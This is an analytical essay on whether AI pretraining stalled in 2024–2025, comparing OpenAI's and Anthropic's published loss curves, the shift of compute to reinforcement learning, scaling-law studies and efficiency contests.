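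The table uses an example piece of code that cl100k splits into 1,000 tokens, on which GPT-4 has a total penalty of 910. It shows the loss of a model that predicts the code equally well but uses o200k.

| Tokens with o200k | Total penalty | Loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 910 | 0.910 |
| 990 | 910 | 0.919 |
| 950 | 910 | 0.958 |

Using 5% fewer tokens would raise the loss by 0.048, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Part of the standstill could therefore be real progress that the new tokenizer hid. The saving on code is probably smaller than 5%, because the larger vocabulary mainly shortens text in languages other than English.

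This correction does not remove the plateau, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are 19 months apart and both use o200k. It also strengthens the case against a ceiling at GPT-4's level, since GPT-4.5 got a lower loss despite the disadvantage of longer tokens. A tokenizer switch made in 2024 can't explain a fall in loss in 2026, although another switch, to shorter tokens, could. The simplest remedy would be to divide the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov used such a tokenizer-independent measure for the open models.

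### Toby Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement. According to Ivanov, one of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured the loss only on code, while its recent models trained with more focus on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at predicting anything else. Raschka treats training on more code as ordinary pretraining work, and cites the share of code in the training mix as one place future gains may come from. Both views can be right, because a better mix is a real improvement for a company that sells coding agents, but the loss on code then overstates the progress of pretraining in general.

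Ivanov checked whether the type of text matters by measuring the open models' losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of collection. This suggests that the type of text matters little, but doesn't settle it. His models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict all kinds of text better. Differences in size could therefore produce most of the correlation and hide a shift towards code among models of similar size. He also had no access to OpenAI's base models.

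Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's pretraining really did improve in 2026. In September, two months before he published the losses, Pachocki wrote that improved pretraining was making models much smarter even when they did not reason in words. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with an OpenAI model code-named Spud, which the company's president described as the product of two years of research.

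However, the 2026 break appears in the loss but not in ECI or MCI, two indices of task scores, which supports Ord. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain the mismatch. It says that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which the loss doesn't measure. For example, better prediction of a single token might add less to the scores of a model that already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR published the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Until someone tests it, the mismatch is a reason to be careful about how much the models improved in 2026, but not to doubt the earlier standstill.

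### How training choices can shift the loss

Developers can change the loss without making a model much more or less capable. Near the end of pretraining, they usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). This lowers the loss noticeably, so a base model measured before this step looks worse than one measured after it. Loss also tends to fall when a model can use more of the preceding text. Code is repetitive, so a model given the first half of a long file can often predict names and patterns in the second half. If OpenAI let newer models use more of each file, their losses would fall partly for that reason.

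A capable model can even be made to look terrible. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Nobody would train such a model by accident, but subtler versions of the trick may exist. Developers might be tempted to use them if they adopt Pachocki's proposal of common limits on loss, because a company could then stay within the limit by making its loss look higher. The published series covers models from before any such limit, so this concern applies to future data.

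### Release dates and the missing compute axis

OpenAI's chart and METR's fit both use models' release dates, although pretraining ends months earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Orion had moved into post-training by November 2024, at least three months before its release as GPT-4.5.

Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it distort the slope. Suppose a company finishes two base models 12 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after two. The releases are then only seven months apart, so the loss appears to fall 1.7 times as fast as it did. Faster releases may have made the decline in 2026 look somewhat steeper, but they are unlikely to have made it look seven times as steep.

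Release dates are a worse problem during the plateau because developers can apply new post-training to an old base model and release the result under a new name. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, started from GPT-4o, and o3 has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. Several points in the flat stretch may therefore be repeated measurements of one base model or of closely related ones. If so, they show that OpenAI had not released a better base model, but not that it had tried and failed to make one.

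Plotting the same losses against pretraining compute, as Raschka has requested, would help separate these possibilities. If OpenAI used about the same compute for most base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the points would bunch together and the plateau would disappear from the chart. If it used far more compute each time, the points would form a horizontal line like Alder's, which would be strong evidence of a ceiling or a cost limit, at least for the methods of those years. If it used less compute to reach the same loss, the points would move left, which would mean that researchers had improved compute efficiency and OpenAI had used the gain to make its models cheaper instead of lowering the loss.

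## What the next unit of compute bought in pretraining and in reinforcement learning

OpenAI has not published that plot, so applying the cost test to pretraining requires outside estimates, open models and small experiments. The test needs two curves here, because companies put computing power where the next unit returns the most. One curve shows how much more pretraining would have improved models in 2024 and 2025, and the other shows how much RL improved them instead.

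### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI had trained each new whole-numbered GPT with roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and that a developer could match an older model with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. The table shows Epoch AI's example and the compute needed for the next tripling.

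| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Cost of tripling pretraining | Cost of tripling post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | $400 million | $4 million |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | $40 million | $4 million |

If tripling either pretraining or post-training brings the same improvement, a developer with the new methods but the old split would have gotten 100 times as much improvement per dollar from post-training as from pretraining. At the new split, it would still have gotten ten times as much. Like the printer maker with the new print head, OpenAI had an alternative that had become much cheaper, whether or not the old work had become less productive.

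According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it was short of time, computing power for experiments, and good training tasks. RL requires the model to attempt each task many times, which takes longer with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, adds that most chips used to run finished models were too small for models with trillions of active parameters.

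The dollar figures are only illustrative. Epoch AI puts the real cost of GPT-4.5 somewhat below the $500 million or so that Grok 4 cost xAI, and says the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Outsiders can also easily misjudge compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate it, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

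The estimate for GPT-5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. Those totals don't show how much of the experimental work was on pretraining.

Epoch AI predicted that growth in training compute would resume, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget becomes $20 million in four months and $200 million in eight, after which each increase costs as much as a large pretraining run. Epoch warned that shortages of text and RL tasks might prevent the growth it predicted. The renewed fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because better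 methods can also lower the loss.

### Whether pretraining had got worse

Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, gives a rough idea of what GPT-4.5 should have achieved. Within eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect pretraining compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay written after GPT-4.5's release, fits a trend of benchmark scores against compute to the eight models and extends it to GPT-4.5, which matched or beat the trend.

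The comparison depends on an estimate of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which the essay makes in three ways:

- Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Reports of 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 days at a third of their top speed give about 2.0 × 10²⁵.
- A hundredfold increase over GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³, gives 3 × 10²⁵.

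The essay settles on 2.5 × 10²⁵ and puts GPT-4.5 at ten times that. The factor of ten fits OpenAI's convention. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the model's developers, quotes one of them as saying that a whole step in the GPT numbers means 100 times more compute. Half a step is therefore a factor of ten.

This is useful evidence, but the trend is a weak basis for comparison. The largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the trend has to be extrapolated to more than six times the compute of any model it is based on. The eight models come in only five sizes, and Meta trained the two smallest partly by having them imitate larger ones, so their own compute understates what went into them. A more serious problem, which a reader of the essay raised, is that post-training had improved since GPT-4 and may have focused more on the benchmarks. GPT-4.5 could therefore have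 matched the trend because better post-training made up for a disappointing base model. Only a comparison of base models could rule that out.

OpenAI's published losses are for base models, and they allow a rough calculation of the marginal return to compute. The loss fell by about 8% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 4% from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Comparing these falls requires knowing how much compute GPT-3.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

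| Assumed compute for GPT-3.5 | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.8% | 3.7% |

Returns had barely changed under the first assumption but had fallen by more than half under the second. The change of tokenizer probably makes GPT-4.5 look somewhat worse than it was, which favours the first assumption, but the data aren't enough to establish which is correct.

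Toby Ord thinks the loss may have kept to its trend while the practical benefit of lowering it shrank. He imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. More training would keep improving its predictions, but the model would hardly become more useful. He argues that GPT-4's generation had already learned from most of the books ever written, so adding more forum comments may not have helped much. In the formula for where the next dollar goes, this would reduce the value of each unit of improvement, not the number of units per dollar.

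A critic replied that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Ord answered that GPT-4 had made whole benchmarks obsolete when it arrived, while GPT-4.5 had gained about half the points on one. Both comparisons reflect two years of progress in post-training, so neither measures the benefit of pretraining alone.

### What RL bought at the same loss

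Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss curve with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When two models have the same loss, most of the difference in their scores comes from later training. The table combines the scores with the losses in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
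| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 |

GPT-4.5's better base model brought it 10 points above GPT-4o, so pretraining still improved performance. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a worse base model. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

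The three Claude models gained 10 points in eight months without any notable change in loss. That gain is about 15 points a year, close to the normal pace for the industry's best models. The first three points came before Anthropic released a reasoning model, so not all of the gain depended on reasoning.

Kaplan was arguing against a safety limit based on loss alone, and he presumably chose examples that make his point clearly. But the scores look sound, since Epoch AI's public index gives GPT-4o 128.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 134.3, all within two points of Anthropic's figures. A bigger caveat is that part of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from the extra computing power they spend reasoning about every question, which GPT-4.5 did not spend.

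The timing of the faster progress also suggests that RL caused it. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's scores began to rise faster only in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's, and suggests that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale RL. If that's right, each speed-up came when the company learned to use RL, which a general change in pretraining would not easily explain.

### How the returns to RL behave

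RL can approach a ceiling of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training models on maths problems. They found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows a saturating curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the compute spent on RL, *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of the next 50,000. The actual results closely followed the prediction.

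The ceiling depends on the method. During RL, one program generates answers and another adjusts the parameters, and small rounding differences between them disturb training. When Khatri and colleagues had both programs calculate the model's last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The next table applies the formula to these two ceilings, using invented values for the starting point (25%), *C*<sub>mid</sub> (5,000 GPU-hours) and *B* (1).

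| GPU-hours | Problems solved, ceiling of 52% | Problems solved, ceiling of 61% | Points gained from the last doubling, ceiling of 61% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 34.0% | 37.0% | – |
| 5,000 | 38.5% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 43.0% | 49.0% | 6.0 |
| 20,000 | 46.6% | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| 40,000 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 3.2 |
| 80,000 | 50.4% | 58.9% | 1.9 |

With the more precise calculation, the model passes 52% at 15,000 GPU-hours, which it would never reach with the old calculation, however much compute it used. Other changes to the method made the model approach its ceiling faster without raising it much. As in lithography, an apparent limit partly reflected the engineering of the time. That limit also applied to one model and one set of about 53,000 problems. Companies can keep adding tasks, and Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*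 (2026).

Ord argues that RL scales poorly even before it reaches a ceiling, in essays including *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative). In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

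He also compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 on a maths competition. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute at answer time, or about 10,000 times more RL compute. By his rough conversion, matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining compute would take a million times more RL compute. He thinks much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which customers pay for with every answer.

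RL still gave a large gain per unit of compute at first, because developers had used so little of it. Kaplan's scores can be used to estimate that gain. RL compute rose about tenfold from o1 to o3, and the score rose by 6.5 points. In Ord's example, RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that each further tenfold increase in RL compute would add another 6.5 points. The table uses GPT-4o's pretraining compute as its unit.

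| Step | Extra compute | Points gained | Points per unit of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining | 0.09 | 6.5 | 72 |
| RL from 10% to 100% | 0.9 | 6.5 | 7 |
| RL from 100% to 1,000% | 9 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Ten times more pretraining | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |

In this estimate, a tenfold increase in RL compute achieves less than the same increase in pretraining compute does, as Ord says, but the first step in RL returns about 65 times as much per unit of compute. The advantage disappears once RL compute exceeds pretraining compute. Ord thinks xAI had roughly reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were not far behind. The inputs are uncertain enough that the factor of 65 could easily be 20 or 200, but either factor would have been a good reason to move compute to RL.

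Ord's critics make three replies. First, developers can train a model on the good answers it found by long reasoning, so that it later reaches them with less. Computing power used to generate answers then also improves the next model. Second, his slopes come from a few charts on which OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Third, experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that better methods can change both the slope and the ceiling, so a slope from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2026. These replies weaken his forecast that progress from RL would soon become too expensive, but they don't affect his explanation of why early RL needed little compute.

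### How to split compute between the two stages

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL is hard to study in large models because each trial is expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used smaller models trained on chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Finally, they applied RL with chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was right. They ran RL on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

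For a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. When a model got one attempt at each puzzle, the best share of compute for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Extra RL could not make up for weak pretraining when the budget was small, but with a larger budget, further pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of compute.

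RL helped much less when a model got sixteen attempts and needed only one success. For the larger models, more RL barely changed the success rate or even lowered it slightly. Extra compute often helped more in pretraining than in RL.

RL can raise the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in sixteen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt. It solves 10% of puzzles with one attempt and 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, with sixteen. After RL, it has a 60% chance on half of the puzzles and no chance on the others. It now solves 30% with one attempt but only 50% with sixteen. Shen and colleagues observed a milder form of this effect. On hard puzzles, RL brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

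Pretraining also made RL more effective. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster as RL compute grew. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and tested 14 checkpoints, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

If large language models behaved like these chess models, the old 100-to-1 split would have given RL far too little compute, at least for products that have to be right the first time. A company could then have improved its models by moving compute to RL, even if pretraining still worked as well as before. But the chess runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and puzzles have a single right answer that a program can check. The direction of the result is more likely to hold for large language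 models than the percentages are.

### A better alternative, a worse pretraining curve, or both

Epoch AI's tenfold saving doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *p* points to a model's score and RL adds *r* points, RL has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 10<sup>*r*/*p*</sup>. The same saving can therefore result from RL adding many points or from extra pretraining adding few.

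| Invented case | Points from ten times more pretraining, *p* | Points from RL, *r* | Pretraining that RL replaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining works as before, and RL is strong | 10 | 10 | 10 times |
| Pretraining has got worse, and RL is modest | 5 | 5 | 10 times |
| Pretraining has got worse, and RL is strong | 5 | 10 | 100 times |

Kaplan's scores rule out the second case, in which RL looked good only because pretraining was poor. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose 15.5 points at the same loss, almost as much as the best models normally gain in a year. RL was therefore a much better use of the next unit of compute, and that alone is enough to explain why companies moved compute to it.

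It is still unknown whether pretraining had also become less productive. GPT-4.5's 10-point gain shows that pretraining still worked, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same effort would once have brought 10 points or 20, because there are no comparable scores and compute figures for the base models before GPT-4. The cost of running a very large model is a separate obstacle that could have kept OpenAI from using GPT-4.5 widely even if its pretraining had gone to plan.

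The formula also treats gains from the two stages as additive, whereas in the chess study better pretraining made RL more productive. GPT-4.5 may therefore have had more potential than its score reflects. Giving it the same RL as o3 would have been a good test, but OpenAI never released such a model. A much higher score than o3's would have shown that the larger base model was worth having, while a similar score would have suggested that the extra pretraining had added little.

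## Who kept scaling pretraining, and what happened when labs returned to it

No AI developer is fully unconstrained in pretraining, in the sense that it would keep lowering the loss regardless of what the finished model costs to run or what the same money would have achieved in RL. A few large companies, the contestants in a speed contest, and some small research teams each come close in one respect.

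### Grok and Llama 4 Behemoth

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about ten times as much pretraining compute for Grok 3, released in February 2025, as for Grok 2. Outside estimates range from about 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is around or above the estimate for GPT-4.5. Grok 3 briefly led Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March. That was a respectable return on a very large run, but votes also reflect post-training, and xAI has not published its losses.

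xAI then made the same choice as OpenAI. Its launch charts for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed about as much pretraining compute as for Grok 3 and ten times as much RL. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that the scale of RL had almost caught up with that of pretraining. So a company with one of the world's largest chip clusters also stopped increasing pretraining for a while. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because xAI was competing on the same benchmarks as everyone else and RL was the cheaper way to raise its scores.

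Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth came closer to being free of running costs, because Meta intended it mainly as a teacher for smaller models. Meta announced it in April 2025 with 288 billion active parameters and a training collection of more than 30 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

$$6 \times 2.88 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{13} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about twice the estimate for GPT-4 and a fifth of that for GPT-4.5. Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests, but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release.

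Behemoth's failure is poor evidence of a ceiling, because OpenAI had already reduced loss with a model that used about five times as much compute. The failure is better evidence that large runs are hard to get right. A developer can spend the money and still get a disappointing model because it chose its data or architecture badly, and outsiders may then mistake the failure for a limit of the technology.

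### A contest to reach a fixed loss

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun work only on pretraining. They compete to train a 124-million-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text in the shortest time. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up during the years when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

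The contest measures how much compute it takes to reach a fixed loss, so it can't run into a floor on the loss. The compute needed kept falling, but much of the progress was catching up with methods that large companies probably had already. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. The factor for invented ideas is the best guide to what remained undiscovered in 2024, and it amounts to an improvement of less than 30% a year.

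The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a later count of 82 steps and a 33-fold speed-up, and gives METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work. The full speed-up equals about 350 compounded 1% gains, so at that rate it took about 5,600 hours, or about $840,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show whether later steps took more work than earlier ones.

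It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a large model. Some of the speed-up comes from using the chips better, not from needing fewer operations. Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters) from the contest, did spread to large models such as Kimi K2. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites experiments in which new algorithms helped more as models grew, which would make a contest on tiny models understate progress, although tricks that work only on tiny models would have the opposite effect.

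Going from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered OpenAI's loss by about 3.7% for a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, if the full factor of 31 had carried over, GPT-4's loss would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.86. The drop would have been visible on OpenAI's chart, but the loss would still have been well above the levels of late 2026.

### Public recipes and a small company

Researchers outside the large companies also kept improving pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and text datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models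 reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and their combined effect was a reduction by a factor of about 44, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

The experiment retraces the research community's progress, so it is not strictly a test of an actor, and its six-year totals don't show how much of that progress came after 2023. Its models also used less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text. They also think better architectures helped mainly by preventing problems such as unstable training, which made larger runs possible, and their measure of compute efficiency doesn't capture this benefit.

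Work by the company Magic comes closer to the scale of commercial models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic measures the loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. The table shows its results on two kinds of text kept out of training.

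| Approximate compute (FLOP) | Loss on private code | Fall from previous run | Loss on research papers | Fall from previous run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | – | 0.527 | – |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 9.8% | 0.463 | 12.1% |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 9.0% | 0.407 | 12.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 4.0% | 0.383 | 5.9% |

The last step produced only about half the gain of the one before. The increase in compute was probably a little less than tenfold, since Magic's costs rose from about $0.5 million to $4 million, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If the pattern holds in further runs, scaling compute alone was producing diminishing gains, even with a recipe that used compute far more efficiently than competitors' did. One step doesn't establish a trend, and both columns come from the same four runs.

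Magic has a strong reason to pursue efficiency because it can't afford 100,000 chips. Having fewer chips also limited its largest run to about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, so it could not test the range where OpenAI's loss had stalled. Magic also found that many changes that help tiny models in the speedrun don't help large ones. Its gain came from dozens of smaller changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. By Magic's comparison, Meta's later model Muse Spark appears to be 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so Meta also found ways to improve pretraining after Behemoth.

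### Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's

Christensen compared disk drive makers to find out whether a plateau came from the component itself or from the firm making it. The same kind of comparison became possible in AI on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses next to OpenAI's. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test text and units.

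A comparison of shapes can still be informative. Suppose that Anthropic's loss is related to the loss the same model would have on OpenAI's text by

$$L_{\text{Anthropic}} = a + b\,L_{\text{OpenAI}}$$

with *a* and *b* unknown. The steepness of the curve depends on *b*, but the ratio between its slopes before and after a given date does not. A flat stretch on one scale would also be flat on the other. The relation may not be a straight line in practice, especially if one test contains more code, but a long standstill should be recognisable in both.

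Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, according to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading. Anthropic's curve has no flat stretch as long as OpenAI's, though it has a shorter one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models that could be later versions of one base model. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

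A shared ceiling or cost limit should have affected both companies, so this comparison suggests OpenAI's plateau had a cause specific to OpenAI. However, if Anthropic started with weaker base models, its loss could have kept falling because it was catching up. The published curves can't rule this out because their heights aren't comparable. OpenAI's later progress rules out a ceiling at its 2024 level, but Anthropic could still have had cheap improvements left while OpenAI faced expensive ones.

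Anthropic did not need enormous training runs to keep improving its models. McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 40% of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Anthropic therefore resembles a firm that kept extending an old component while others concluded that only a much bigger one would help. However, some of its 2026 models may have used more compute, and Anthropic has not disclosed the compute for the internal system at the lowest point on its curve.

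### Which companies trained new base models

The third test needs evidence that labs put effort back into scaling pretraining, and a new version number isn't enough. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's models as mostly modifications of one another, and guesses that the company's recent base models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. The table gives the best first-hand evidence for later models.

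| Model | Released | Evidence of new pretraining | Disclosed training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Google states in the model card that it did not modify or fine-tune an earlier model | None |
| GPT-5.3 | Early 2026 | OpenAI measured a lower base-model loss than for GPT-5.2 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Loss close to GPT-4.5's, clearly below GPT-5.2's | None |
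| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Loss more than 0.1 below GPT-5.2's | None |
| Claude models of 2026 | Throughout the year | Anthropic's loss continued to fall | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for most |

Gemini 3 was the first public success. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited better pretraining and better post-training, and wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Without loss or compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

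Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, calls GPT-5.5 the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), concentrates on what the product can do. If the AI Futures Project is right that GPT-4.1 had its own base model, Machine Herald's description can't be literally true, because GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss series is better evidence. A lower base-model loss means OpenAI either pretrained a new model or gave an old one more pretraining, and it had begun doing one or the other by GPT-5.3.

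In December 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the *Core Memory* podcast that two years of putting resources into reasoning had weakened the company's pretraining. He and Pachocki had spent the previous six months rebuilding it. This is unusually direct evidence of redirected effort, and the dates fit, since work that resumed in mid-2025 could plausibly have reached products in early 2026. At the launch of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026).

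But gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which implies that it tried. The Information reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was developing a model partly to fix bugs in its pretraining process. A team short of people and computing power is more likely to leave bugs unfixed, so this is compatible with Chen's account. Still, if OpenAI made serious attempts that failed for technical reasons, it put more effort into pretraining in those years than Chen's remark suggests.

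The incentives had also changed. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems connect 72 chips so that they can run a large model together. According to Machine Herald, OpenAI reports that these systems cut the cost of a million tokens by a factor of 35 compared with earlier generations. If running costs had kept OpenAI from using models as large as GPT-4.5 widely, this hardware may have removed that limit just as the researchers returned. RL's early cost advantage had probably shrunk too, as Epoch AI had expected.

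### Four explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast from early 2026 as it had before, though the ratio could be from four to ten depending on how METR fits the lines. The table lists what one would expect to see under each of the four main explanations.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in the loss | Other expected evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resumed effort, with stored research and hardware | A fast fall when the new models arrive, then a slower one as the backlog runs out | Little change at companies that never stopped |
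| AI speeding up research | A fall that stays fast or becomes faster | A similar change at every company with good AI researchers |
| Better training data | A larger fall on the kinds of text the company added | Lower losses without a matching increase in compute |
| A measurement artefact | No break on new text, or after a correction for tokenizers | No break in task scores |

These explanations can combine. A company that resumes pretraining will probably use better data and let AI systems help to select it.

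### Stored research and hardware

gw proposes the first explanation as the one that others have to beat. It starts from the two years of research behind Spud, which became GPT-5.5. gw then counts five to six months between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few successive increases in scale, perhaps overlapping.

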